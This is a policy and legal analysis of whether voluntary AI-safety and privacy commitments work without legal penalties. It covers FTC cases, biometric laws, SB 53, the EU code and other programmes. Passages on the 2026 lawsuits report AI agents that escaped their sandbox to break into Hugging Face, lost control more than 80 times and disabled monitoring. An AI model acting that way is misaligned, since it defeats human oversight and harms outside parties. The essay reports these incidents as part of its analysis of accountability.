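Everalbum, which ran a photo storage app called Ever, told users that it wouldn't apply face recognition to their photos unless they turned it on. According to the FTC, this was true only in Illinois, Texas, Washington State and the European Union. Everyone else had face recognition on by default, and until April 2019 they couldn't turn it off. Everalbum settled in 2021. It paid no fine but had to delete the face data it had collected without consent and the algorithms it had built with users' photos.

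Facebook paid far more because it was already under an order. According to GAO, the FTC accused it of implying to about 60 million users that they could choose to turn on face recognition, when it was already on by default. Facebook agreed to a $5 billion penalty in 2019, but the case included several other privacy allegations, so we can't tell how much of the penalty was for face recognition.

The Everalbum and Facebook cases were about broken promises, but the Rite Aid case was mainly about unfairness. Between 2012 and 2020 the pharmacy chain used face recognition in hundreds of stores to spot people it suspected of shoplifting or other misconduct. The FTC said that false matches had led staff to follow, search or publicly accuse customers, including an 11-year-old girl. In 2023 Rite Aid accepted a five-year ban on using the technology for surveillance. It disputed the allegations and said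 it had only run a pilot program, which it had ended more than three years earlier.

NTIA's 2016 document excluded the use of face recognition against shoplifting, so Rite Aid could have adopted every recommendation without promising anything about the conduct that led to the ban. To prove unfairness rather than a broken promise, the FTC has to show that a practice causes or is likely to cause substantial injury, that consumers can't reasonably avoid the injury, and that the practice's benefits don't outweigh it. In 2012, Rubinstein and Hirsch urged the FTC to use this power, but it didn't do so until more than a decade later, after people had been hurt.

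The states collected more money for face recognition alone. Illinois lets people sue companies that take their biometric data without consent, for $1,000 per negligent violation and $5,000 per reckless or intentional one. In Texas only the attorney general can sue, for up to $25,000 per violation.

| Company | Law | Settlement |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook | Illinois | $650 million, 2021 |
| TikTok | Illinois, with other privacy claims | $92 million, 2022 |
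| Google | Illinois | $100 million, 2022 |
| Meta (formerly Facebook) | Texas | $1.4 billion, 2024 |
| Clearview AI | Illinois, with claims from other states | A 23% stake in the company, worth about $52 million, 2025 |
| Google | Texas, with claims about location and private browsing | $1.375 billion, 2025 |

Facebook first offered $550 million to settle the Illinois case and raised its offer after the judge questioned whether it was enough. Even the higher sum was far less than the $7 billion Facebook could have owed, at $1,000 for each of the about seven million people the case covered.

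These laws seem to have constrained companies. In November 2021 Facebook announced that it would shut down face recognition on its site and delete the templates of more than a billion people. It cited public concern and unclear rules. It also had many reasons to worry about its reputation, so the Illinois settlement may not have been decisive. Differences in what companies did from place to place are better evidence. Everalbum gave people a choice about face recognition only in places with consent laws. When Meta began testing face recognition again in 2024, to catch fraudulent ads that used celebrities' faces, it left out Illinois and Texas. Each company used the same technology everywhere, so the law is the obvious explanation for the difference.

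But a law does little if nobody enforces it. Texas brought its first case under its biometric law in 2022, well over a decade after passing it. Complaints from the public don't make up for the lack of enforcement either. The FTC received only about 155 complaints about face recognition in the five years to February 2020, perhaps because people rarely know when a camera has recognized them.

### Could breaking a safety framework be deception?

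An AI company that breaks its safety framework may have deceived its customers, but the FTC would have to show that the framework mattered to their decision to buy. A customer choosing a chatbot to write emails may never have heard of it. The company could also argue that skipping a test for biological weapons made no difference to the sale, because any harm would probably fall on someone other than the customer.

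The FTC has good grounds to treat an AI company's safety promises as material to its customers, even when those promises mainly protect other people. It presumes that express claims and safety claims are material, and customers do pay for products that do less harm to others. In 2016 it sued Volkswagen for advertising "clean diesel" cars that cheated on emissions tests, although most of the people who breathed the fumes hadn't bought one. The customers can also be organizations. In 2024 the FTC brought a case against Evolv, which had sold AI weapon scanners to schools and stadiums, for overstating what the scanners could detect. An AI company's business customers are more likely than casual users to have read its safety documents.

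The wording of the frameworks is a bigger obstacle. When a company promises to release a model only if it judges the safeguards sufficient, it is promising to form an opinion. The FTC can act if the company doesn't honestly hold that opinion or misrepresents the basis for it. It would have a strong case if internal emails showed that testers thought a model was over the threshold while the company published the opposite.

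A company can also revise its safety framework before doing something the old version ruled out. The FTC has limited this practice in privacy. In 2004 it acted against Gateway Learning, which had promised not to share customers' data, changed its policy, and then rented out data it had collected under the old one. The old promise still applied to that data. But an AI company that publicly drops its promise to pause hasn't taken anything from customers in return for that promise, except perhaps from those with long contracts.

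The White House and Seoul commitments were made to governments but published, so customers could rely on them too. The rules for government reviews of new models are unpublished, so a company that breaks them can hardly have misled consumers. A company that knowingly lied to federal officials about a test could be committing a crime, but it would not be lying if it merely changed its mind about a voluntary promise.

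### Promises to investors

Anthropic listed its shares on November 19, 2026, which gave many more people a reason to sue if its safety statements are false. Fraud law already covered its private investors. The listing also made the company liable for any material falsehood in its offering document, even if it believed the statement was true. For other statements, investors usually have to prove that the company knew the statement was false or was reckless about whether it was true, and that they lost money as a result.

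The sums could be much larger than in a consumer case. Anthropic sold about $81 billion of shares. If the offering document had misdescribed its safety tests and the shares lost a tenth of their offer price when this became known, investors could claim up to about $8 billion, before any defenses reduced the amount.

Courts distinguish between factual statements about safety and general statements of values. Massey Energy, a coal company, told investors that it put safety first and cited its accident rates before an explosion in one of its mines killed 29 people in 2010. A court let the investors' case go ahead, and the company settled for $265 million. In 2017 an appeals court rejected a suit by Hewlett-Packard shareholders, who had sued after the chief executive broke the company's code of ethics. The court regarded the code as a set of aspirations. A published schedule for risk reports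 is closer to Massey's accident rates, and a general promise to develop AI responsibly is closer to Hewlett-Packard's code.

Securities law protects safety only indirectly. Investors can recover a loss if the share price falls, but a lab that secretly skips a costly test may make its investors richer until something goes wrong. The company can also protect itself by warning that it may change its safety framework at any time. So the law mainly deters a listed company from overstating its caution, and does little to make it more cautious.

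### The investigations and lawsuits of 2026

The FTC said that it was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic on September 30, the day after the White House accord, as Walker (2026), in *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs*, reported. By the end of November, authorities had taken these steps:

| Date | Authority | Target | Grounds | Does it rest on false assurances? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
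| June | Florida | OpenAI and Sam Altman | Concealing ChatGPT's dangers and harming residents | Partly |
| October 14 | Eight states | OpenAI | Misleading users about ChatGPT's safety | Largely |
| October 14 and 26 | FTC | OpenAI, Anthropic and others | Possible unfair or deceptive practices | Not yet known |
| November 16 | California | OpenAI | Unfair competition and public nuisance | Partly |

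The FTC's demands to OpenAI and Anthropic were each more than 50 pages long, according to *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026). They covered safety incidents, safeguards, marketing materials and privacy policies. The FTC would need the marketing materials for a deception case, since it has to show what the companies told people. It could use the incident records for an unfairness case as well. An FTC spokesperson confirmed that the agency was looking for possible consumer protection violations, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, but it has not accused either company of one.

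On October 26, the day Anthropic began pitching its shares to investors, the FTC demanded that its executives testify. Curi (2026), in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*, reported that Anthropic said the investigation could bring significant costs and changes to how it designs its models. That statement is more a warning to investors than an answer to the FTC. The FTC also demanded testimony from people at other AI companies.

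The earlier state suits are about ChatGPT as a product. In *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*, Florida's attorney general accuses the company of suppressing internal safety warnings and marketing ChatGPT to children while concealing serious risks. The eight states that followed in October allege that the chatbot gives dangerous medical advice and encourages paranoia and violence. OpenAI replied that it had built protections for children into ChatGPT and would keep improving it. These cases could make OpenAI more careful about what it tells parents, but they don't depend on its promises about catastrophic risks.

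California's suit bears much more directly on those promises. Attorney General Rob Bonta opened a formal investigation of the Hugging Face break-in in August and served OpenAI with a subpoena in late September, according to his office's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026). He sued seven weeks later. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI had assured the public that it monitored its models robustly and tested them in secure environments, but that it missed signs that its agents had escaped and learned of the attack from Hugging Face days later. The complaint also alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies and admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

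Breaking an internal policy supports a deception claim only if OpenAI had led people to believe that it followed the policy, or if the breach made its description of its safeguards false. Bonta also argues that OpenAI created a public nuisance, a condition that endangers the public, by testing dangerous models without adequate safeguards. That claim doesn't depend on what OpenAI said, so a court could reject every deception claim and still order OpenAI to change its tests.

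OpenAI answered that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. It pointed to the technical and independent reports it had published, its stronger safeguards, and its cooperation with Bonta's office (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). Bonta disputes that OpenAI cooperated, saying it answered his subpoenas mostly with public material and redacted messages. OpenAI is right that Anthropic and Meta had similar incidents, which is a reason to investigate them too, but those incidents don't show whether OpenAI's own assurances were accurate.

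*California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports that Bonta wants OpenAI to give up profits from the practices and is seeking penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. The total will depend on how the court counts violations. If each of the 80 losses of control were one violation, each defendant would owe $200,000, which is trivial for OpenAI. If each misleading message to a customer counted separately, the total could be enormous. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh. The penalties were that large because the company had sent so many misleading communications.

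California had a named victim and a known date in the Hugging Face break-in. Nobody has brought a comparable case over a late model card or a vague safeguard. So far, governments seem much more likely to act on a broken safety promise after an accident than before one.

### Will companies promise less?

If a company can be sued over a promise, its lawyers have reason to tell it not to make one. NTIA's app code warned developers about this. AI companies could respond to the risk of lawsuits by publishing less or by replacing "will" with "may".

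Customers learn very little from a promise that a lab can break without penalty. Suppose a safety promise is worth 10 to a lab in extra trust, and a careful lab has a 5% chance of breaking it while a careless lab has a 50% chance. With no penalty, both labs will make the promise, so customers can't use it to tell them apart. With a penalty of 40, the careful lab still makes the promise because its expected penalty is only 2, but the careless lab doesn't because its expected penalty is 20. Fewer labs make the promise, but customers can now use it to identify the careful one.

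A careless lab that promises nothing can still build dangerous models. Penalizing broken promises helps only if customers, investors or officials treat a missing promise as a warning, or if the law also covers companies that promised nothing. After Rite Aid, a lab can't assume that making no promises will protect it from the FTC. If California's nuisance claim succeeds, it would extend the same risk to testing. Laws that require a framework also set a minimum for what a company must promise.

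Liability has not clearly been the main reason for the retreat so far. Anthropic withdrew its general promise to pause in February 2026, months before the FTC's investigation began, and cited competition. A company might prefer to cite competition rather than legal risk, but competition is enough to explain the withdrawal. Any effect of the 2026 cases should appear in later revisions, for example if companies replace dates and required tests with statements of intent.

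The cases may discourage labs from disclosing problems more than from making promises. Bonta supported his claims with OpenAI's own reports, including its October disclosure that agents inside the company had been able to disable monitoring. A lab that had looked less carefully, or had not disclosed what it found, would have given him less to cite. Also in October, the federal government's Super Intelligence Force, which the FTC's chairman co-chairs, announced an industry-wide mandate to report and fix incidents immediately, according to Curi. Such a mandate protects honest companies only if officials can also catch the ones that don't report.

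## Codes with a law behind them

If Kaminski is right about why NTIA's codes required so little, similar promises should become more demanding once companies face a penalty for refusing or breaking them. The privacy codes can't test this, because Congress never passed the law that the Obama administration wanted alongside them. AI offers a rough test, because the European Union and three American states have, since 2025, attached legal penalties to promises much like those companies made at the White House and in Seoul.

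### How Europe wrote its code

The EU's AI Act came into force in August 2024 and applies in stages. It requires companies that supply general-purpose AI models in Europe to document them and have a copyright policy. Companies with the most powerful models must also assess and reduce "systemic risks", such as help with weapons or loss of control over AI. The Act leaves the details to a code of practice, much as the 2012 blueprint left the details of its bill of rights to NTIA's codes.

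The Act also contained a penalty default, which let the European Commission, the EU's executive, write common rules itself if an adequate code wasn't ready by August 2025. The Act's duties would apply either way, so companies couldn't escape regulation by letting the talks fail.

Nearly 1,000 participants took part in developing the EU code, according to Hill (2025) in *EU publishes General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. They could comment and attend meetings, but thirteen independent experts wrote the text. One was Yoshua Bengio, a prominent AI researcher who has warned of catastrophic risks. The experts could include a clause that companies disliked, although they knew companies might then refuse to sign. In NTIA's face recognition talks, by contrast, the least willing participants could keep a consent rule out.

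The talks began in September 2024. According to the law firm Paul Weiss, the experts went through three drafts and missed their May 2025 target before the Commission published the final code on July 10. The process took about as long as NTIA's drone talks.

The list of compulsory risks got shorter during drafting. The first draft included large-scale discrimination, but the experts had made it optional by the third. The final list has four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. Companies must also consider other risks, including risks to fundamental rights, but have more freedom to decide which of them count.

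Civil society groups objected to this change and to the process. Corporate Europe Observatory, which monitors lobbying, complained that AI companies had their own workshops with the experts. Reporters Without Borders, a press freedom group, quit the talks, and the drafting continued without it, as had happened at NTIA.

In early July 2025 the heads of more than forty European companies, including Airbus and the French AI company Mistral, complained that the rules were too strict and asked the EU to suspend parts of the Act for two years. The Commission refused, and Mistral signed the code. It evidently preferred signing to the alternatives once the law was certain to apply.

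| Stage | NTIA's codes | The EU's code |
|---|---|---|
| Law at the outset | A proposal that Congress never passed | The AI Act |
| Author | The participants | Independent experts |
| If talks failed | Nothing changed | The Commission could write the rules |
| Approval | None needed | The Commission and a board of member states |
| Refusing to sign | No consequence | The company must prove compliance another way |
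| Breach | A possible deception case | Investigation, orders to fix or withdraw a model, and fines |

The safety chapter applies only to the most powerful models. A company that signs it must write a safety framework and send the EU's AI Office a report on each model, normally before release. It must usually bring in outside evaluators too. The company also promises to go ahead with a model only if it finds the systemic risks acceptable.

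That last promise resembles the one from Seoul, and the company still proposes its own criteria for what is acceptable. But it has to justify them to the AI Office, which can test the model itself, a role that nobody had under the Seoul text.

### Signing, refusing and signing in part

Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025) lists Amazon, Google, Microsoft, IBM, OpenAI and Mistral among the first signatories. Most of the leading American developers signed, which is more informative than the total of 26, because some of the others were small companies without a model powerful enough for the safety chapter. Google signed but warned that the Act and the code could slow AI development in Europe.

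Meta refused to sign, saying the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. xAI signed only the safety chapter, so it has to demonstrate compliance on transparency and copyright by other means. The first list of signatories included no Chinese companies.

A company that refuses to sign the code is still bound by the Act and has to show that its own methods are adequate. The Commission suggested doing this by comparing them with the code and explaining any gaps. It also warned that companies that hadn't signed might get more requests for information. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* that signatories could expect less scrutiny and smaller fines.

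This gives companies a reason to sign that app developers didn't have in 2013, when they lost nothing by refusing NTIA's code. Suppose that following the EU's code costs a company 10 and proving compliance another way costs 12. If the company intends to obey the Act, it will sign even if it would rather have no code at all. The US government accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign. Meta's refusal shows that they had a choice, but Kaminski's theory depends on companies feeling some such pressure.

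Mistral made a voluntary promise in Seoul to publish a safety framework, and it hasn't. When it later signed the EU's code, it took on a duty to give the AI Office a framework for any model above the threshold. The law may therefore have produced a framework where the voluntary promise didn't. Outsiders can't easily check, because the code requires companies to publish only a summary, and only when this is needed to deal with the risks.

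The Commission had said that, for the first year, it would treat signatories as acting in good faith even if they didn't fully follow the code at once. Since August 2, 2026, it has been able to demand documents, evaluate models, order changes and impose fines. For models already on the market when the duties began, it can enforce those duties only from August 2027.

No fine or order against a model developer under these powers is known. The AI Office calls "technical compliance dialogues" its first tool of choice. Wilson Sonsini (2026), a law firm, notes that the office may turn to its formal powers if these talks don't resolve its concerns, but finds it hard to predict how it will use them. The talks could lead a company to strengthen its safeguards without the public knowing, or they could go on indefinitely. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, published by Lawfare, argues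 that the first months of enforcement will shape whether companies treat the code as a serious compliance framework or a "voluntary gesture".

The Commission has been willing to use other laws against AI companies. In January 2026 it opened a formal investigation of X over sexualized images made with the chatbot Grok, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). The Commission opened that investigation under the Digital Services Act, which governs online platforms.

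### Three American laws

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed Senate Bill 53 in September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. Its most extensive duties apply to companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and that, together with their affiliates, had over $500 million in revenue the previous year. A well-funded lab that doesn't sell anything yet, even one with a very powerful model, would avoid most of these duties.

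California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires such a company to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The framework must describe the company's approach to ten subjects, including thresholds, outside assessment, security and internal use. But the law doesn't set the thresholds or specify how well the safeguards must work.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027 and also applies to large developers with over $500 million in revenue. The table compares the two laws with the EU's rules for the most powerful models.

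| | EU | California | New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident reports | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
| Largest fine | 3% of worldwide revenue, or €15 million if that is more | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
| Outside checks | Independent evaluators in most cases, under the code | Describe any use of them | No required audit |

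Illinois passed a similar law, Senate Bill 315, in 2026, and it also takes effect at the start of 2027. It requires annual independent audits of large frontier developers beginning in 2028, so outside review would no longer depend on a company's invitation. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes it as the first state law to require such audits.

The fines in California and New York are tiny for the largest companies. A company with $30 billion in annual revenue takes in $1 million about every 18 minutes. The EU could fine the same company up to $900 million. Fortune (2025) reported that Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, called California's penalties relatively weak even compared with the EU's. A court could count several violations, and a public finding against a company would hurt its reputation. But if a company could save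 $20 million by skipping a test, a single $1 million fine wouldn't deter it, even if it was certain to be caught.

Legislators had considered tougher terms. *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, lists the changes they made to meet opponents' concerns. They cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million, raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, and dropped independent audits that would have started in 2030. New York's legislature first passed a bill that barred developers from releasing a model posing an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that removed this prohibition and brought the bill closer to California's law.

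Theory predicts this lobbying, because companies can weaken a legislative threat by making a law less likely or by making it cheaper to comply with. The prediction that companies refuse flat prohibitions seems to hold for statutes as well as codes.

### A broken promise before and after SB 53

Suppose a lab's framework promises to test before every release whether the model can help with cyberattacks, and the lab releases a model without running the test. Before 2026, the FTC could have brought a deception case, but it would have had to show that the promise mattered to customers. If the lab had never said publicly that it followed its framework, even that case would have been doubtful.

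Under SB 53, California's attorney general only has to show that a lab skipped a test that its framework required. The lab must also publish a report summarizing its risk assessments and their results by the time it releases the model. A lab that skipped the test therefore has to disclose this in the report, omit it and risk a penalty for an incomplete report, or lie, which is a separate violation.

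SB 53's rule on timing would have applied to the late reports on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and xAI's Grok 4 if it had been in force in 2025. Google called its release experimental, but it would be hard to argue that SB 53's exception for releases made mainly to develop or evaluate a model covers a model that anyone could use.

The lab could instead change its framework first. SB 53 gives it 30 days to publish a material change and the reasons for it, so it could arguably remove the promised test, release the model the next day, and disclose the change and its reasons four weeks later. If it let people believe in the meantime that the old version still applied, it could be liable for a misleading statement, unless it had acted reasonably and in good faith.

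The first known complaint under SB 53 shows how much still depends on a company's wording. In the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, the Midas Project argued that OpenAI had broken the law by breaking its own framework. The attorney general can investigate, and a court can decide whose reading of the framework is right. The attorney general's office told Fortune (2026) that it was committed to enforcing state law. No penalty is known in this case or any other under SB 53.

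Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, thought violating SB 53 would be especially embarrassing because the law requires so little. He described its main duty as "basically just adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice" and be honest about it. That fairly describes the framework duty but omits the whistleblower protections. The law forbids contracts that stop safety staff from reporting catastrophic dangers to the authorities, and it requires large developers to give those staff an anonymous internal reporting channel. These protections include part of what *A Right to Warn* asked companies for in 2024.

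### The break-in that SB 53 missed

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, half a year after SB 53 took effect. At an August 10 hearing, an official from California's emergency services office said the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. Most of the law's reporting categories require death, injury or catastrophic harm. Another category covers models that deceive their developer to get around its controls, but only if the deception materially increases catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it.

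Legislators had narrowed some of these categories to cases of actual harm while trying to win over opponents. A company therefore has to report certain accidents only if they cause harm, although incident reporting is largely meant to help people learn from harmless ones.

Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, also said at the hearing that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with the rest of the law. The state's first public summary of incident reports is not due until January 2027, and companies' quarterly summaries of the risks of internal use are confidential.

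The title page of the California Attorney General's November complaint against OpenAI cites older state laws, not SB 53. The suit also shows how much a company can leave out when disclosure is voluntary. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 of the more than 80 losses of control it acknowledged to investigators.

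The incident did produce pressure for a stronger law. On August 21, OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to models still in training or testing. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that the company hadn't supported the bill until Newsom signed it. Pranav Dixit of Business Insider offered a cynical reading, in which OpenAI advertises how well its unreleased models can hack and then takes credit for slowing them down. But OpenAI asked for a specific duty that would have covered its own accident, not just for more regulation in general.

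### Did promises follow the threat?

The threat of law has risen and fallen since 2023 and has differed between the US federal government, California and the EU. The next table compares it with what companies promised.

| Period | Threat of law | Companies' promises |
|---|---|---|
| July 2023 to August 2024 | Rising. The White House promises to seek legislation, the EU passes the AI Act, and SB 1047 passes in California | White House and Seoul commitments |
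| September 2024 to August 2025 | Falling in the US, firm in Europe | Most frameworks appear. OpenAI adds its clause on rivals. Most leading developers sign the EU's code |
| September 2025 to June 2026 | Mixed. California and New York pass laws while the president tries to block state laws | Anthropic drops its general promise to pause |
| Since July 2026 | Rising in the states, weak in Congress | OpenAI asks for a stronger SB 53. Six companies sign the White House accord |

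SB 1047 was the most serious American threat of legislation in the first period. It would have required developers to have annual outside audits and to be able to shut a model down. OpenAI and other large companies opposed it, and eight members of California's congressional delegation urged Newsom to veto it, which he did in September 2024. In his veto message, quoted in KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, he objected that a law aimed only at the largest models could give people "a false sense of security".

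In 2025 the threat of government action shifted partly from companies to the states. The House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws, but the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1. In November, 36 attorneys general opposed an attempt to put a similar provision into a defense bill (California Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Bonta, Bipartisan Coalition Urge Congress to Stand Up*, 2025). In December, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. He can't repeal a state law by order, but a company could reasonably have thought SB 53 was less likely to last.

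The first period fits the theory well. Companies made their boldest promises, including the one not to deploy a model above its risk threshold, while several governments were preparing laws. The second period fits poorly, because nine more companies had published frameworks by March 2025 even though Newsom had vetoed SB 1047 and the new president had revoked Biden's executive order on AI. Those companies were meeting a deadline they had accepted in Seoul, so the threat of legislation may affect companies even after it fades. European rules were also on the way, and a global company can't ignore them.

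Anthropic's retreat in February 2026 is hard to explain. It came two months after Trump's order, when the federal threat was weak, but also less than two months after SB 53 took effect. A law that binds a company to its own framework gives the company a new reason to promise less in it. But Anthropic had supported SB 53 and cited competition as its reason for the retreat, so it doesn't seem to have been avoiding the law.

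Since July 2026, the threat of law and companies' promises have both grown. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) reported that Newsom ordered new safety rules in September that would revive parts of SB 1047. The White House accord followed later that month. But the break-ins alarmed companies and legislators at the same time, and companies might have promised outside auditors even if no legislature had reacted. Four periods with so many simultaneous changes aren't enough to establish that the threat of law caused the promises.

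Companies' attitude to law may also have changed. OpenAI supported the New York and Illinois laws and now wants a national law with mandatory safety standards. It calls its approach "reverse federalism", in which states pass compatible rules that eventually become the national standard. But a company that faces several state laws can prefer a single federal one even if it would rather have none, especially if the federal law overrides stricter state laws. A company's support for legislation is therefore weak evidence that it would accept burdensome rules, unless it specifies which rules it supports.

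### Who supplied the template

Defenders of voluntary commitments can point out that these laws grew out of such commitments. California's legislators wrote in SB 53 that the major developers had already made safety frameworks "an industry best practice", and that reporting had to be mandatory because not all developers were reporting enough. Brookings describes the law as an attempt to turn years of voluntary commitments into public accountability. The EU's experts could also draw on frameworks that companies had been using for more than a year.

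The privacy codes have no comparable legacy. Illinois and Texas wrote their face recognition laws before NTIA's talks began, and the drone code's drafters asked legislators not to use it as a template.

But SB 53 also kept the faults of the company frameworks it was modeled on. It still lets companies set the thresholds, judge the evidence and decide when to revise. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment by Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, defends this approach as a way to gather evidence when regulating too early and too late are both risky. It argues that companies have much of the expertise and that officials can check their claims. California currently requires no independent audit, so officials take far more of those claims on trust than they verify.

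Legislators might also have reached the same point sooner without the voluntary stage. In 2024, when few companies had published a framework, SB 1047 already included audits and a shutdown requirement. A former OpenAI employee told Mission Local that the bill would have put state policy about two years ahead. But a law written that early might have locked in tests and thresholds that nobody yet knew how to design, and Newsom's veto suggests that the bill lacked the support it needed to become law.

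California may stop letting AI companies set their own safety standards, which is the part of the template they value most. In November 2026 a state report recommended that the state, "not companies themselves", set baseline standards, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). The report also recommended mandatory independent testing and state powers to order an emergency shutdown and to cap the use of AI to build its own successors. These are only recommendations, and legislators weakened SB 53 considerably before passing it. If they adopt even the first, a company could no longer meet its legal duty just by keeping an easy promise it wrote for itself.

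## Other voluntary programmes, and how much weight the comparison bears

One agency convened all three privacy codes within four years, so they may not be typical of voluntary rule-making. Similar programs for web browsing, chemicals, nuclear power and software security, some of which left much better data, suggest that the codes were fairly typical of programs with no outside penalty.

### Do Not Track

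Do Not Track was a browser setting that told every website a user visited that the user didn't want to be tracked. In September 2011 a working group of the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which writes technical standards for the web, began turning it into a standard. *The Promise and Shortcomings of Privacy Multistakeholder Policymaking* (Tene and Hughes, 2014) draws on the group's records and on interviews with six people involved in these or similar talks.

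By March 2014 the group had held 105 conference calls, typically 90 minutes each, and many days of meetings, but it still hadn't settled what "tracking" meant. It listed 99 participants from 42 organizations.

Nobody was sure what counted as agreement, and the chairs sometimes took a poll by asking people to hum. A large company paid more than $68,000 to take part, and some advocates accused the advertising industry of paying for as many seats as possible. Jonathan Mayer, a Stanford graduate student who took part as an invited expert, thought the industry did this to make it very hard to reach any agreement it disliked. Another advocate, Alexander Hanff, pointed out that delay suited companies because they could keep tracking people while the talks lasted. But Tene and Hughes also heard from industry participants who worried less about the advocates than about rivals using the standard to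 gain an advantage.

In August 2012 Microsoft decided to turn the setting on by default in Internet Explorer, which had more than half the desktop browser market. All six interviewees described this as a disaster for the talks. Advertisers had been willing to discuss a setting that users would have to find and switch on, because they knew that most wouldn't, but they were not willing to honor one that was on by default. The main coalition of advertising groups left the talks in September 2013. Like the AI companies, the advertisers were much more willing to discuss a promise while they expected it to cost them little.

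Outside pressure sometimes helped. Mayer recalled that the advertising side hinted at concessions when browser makers looked ready to block tracking. The browser makers could do this without anyone's consent, so they briefly posed the kind of threat that NTIA's talks lacked.

The group eventually defined tracking, roughly as collecting data about someone's activity across different contexts and using it outside the context it came from. But W3C's *Tracking Preference Expression (DNT)* (2019) doesn't specify what a website must do when a user asks it not to track them. W3C published the text as a note instead of a full standard, because too few companies had adopted it, and closed the group.

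California has since revived the idea by law. According to BCLP's *How the California Opt Me Out Act Will Impact the AdTech Ecosystem* (2025), state privacy law already required websites to recognize a browser signal that opts a user out, and the new act makes browser developers offer one. So the signal was technically workable, but websites had no reason to obey the voluntary version.

### Responsible Care

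Chemical companies adopted a much broader code, Responsible Care, in 1989, five years after an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Between 1980 and 1990, the share of Americans with a favorable opinion of the industry fell from 30% to 14%. The main trade association made the code a condition of membership. The code contained more than 100 management practices, but let each company set its own targets and assess its own progress. When King and Lenox tested the results in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* in 2000, the association had not expelled any company for falling short.

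King and Lenox could do this because federal law had required factories to report their toxic emissions since 1987. They followed 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 firms until 1996 and weighted each chemical by its toxicity. They compared each facility with others of similar size in the same industry.

Members reduced their relative emissions more slowly than non-members did. The gap was small, about a ninth of the standard deviation in firms' yearly changes. It was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox compared each firm only with itself over time, but that test relied on the few firms that joined or left after 1990. They concluded that the program had probably not made its members improve faster, but were more cautious about saying it had slowed them down.

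A comparison with the years before the code supports the same conclusion. After 1990 the average non-member cut its emissions about 11 percentage points a year faster than before, while the average member sped up by only about 2 points. The industry's total emissions fell by nearly half over the period, so a trade association that looked only at its members' totals could have credited the code with an improvement that was happening anyway, and faster among non-members.

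There are other possible explanations. Members may have reported their emissions more carefully, or done the easy work before 1990. King and Lenox also suggest that the code may have shifted public pressure onto the companies outside it. If so, the code helped by pushing those companies to improve, but a comparison with non-members would count that improvement against it.

Dirtier firms were more likely to be members, which complicates the earlier prediction that the companies causing the worry will be the least likely to sign. If nobody enforces a code, a company with a bad record can join to deflect criticism. Membership also came with the trade association's other benefits, so firms may have joined for those rather than for the code. This is one more reason to treat an AI company's signature as weak evidence about its conduct.

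The code may have protected the industry's reputation better than it protected the public. Barnett and King found in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* that an accident at one chemical company did less harm to other companies after the industry set up its program. That benefits the companies, but it also weakens the pressure on them to become safer.

The evidence on accidents is more favorable. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, studied 2,963 plants between 1988 and 2001. To separate the code's effect from differences between firms that join and firms that don't, they used regulatory pressure over pollution, which made firms more likely to join but shouldn't have affected accidents directly. *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation*, by Li, Khanna and Vidovic, lists the 2013 paper among the studies that found members'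 performance improved. Companies have more reason of their own to prevent explosions than to cut emissions, because an explosion damages their plants and injures their workers, while much of the harm from emissions falls on other people. A code that spreads good practice could therefore reduce accidents even if it didn't reduce emissions.

From 2005 the association required outside certification, the reform critics had wanted. Two studies compared members' plants with other plants before and after the change.

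| Study | Sample, 1996 to 2010 | Effect of certification |
|---|---|---|
| *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (2019) | 821 plants | None discernible on emissions |
| Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018), in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* | 1,136 facilities of 566 firms | None significant on accidents |

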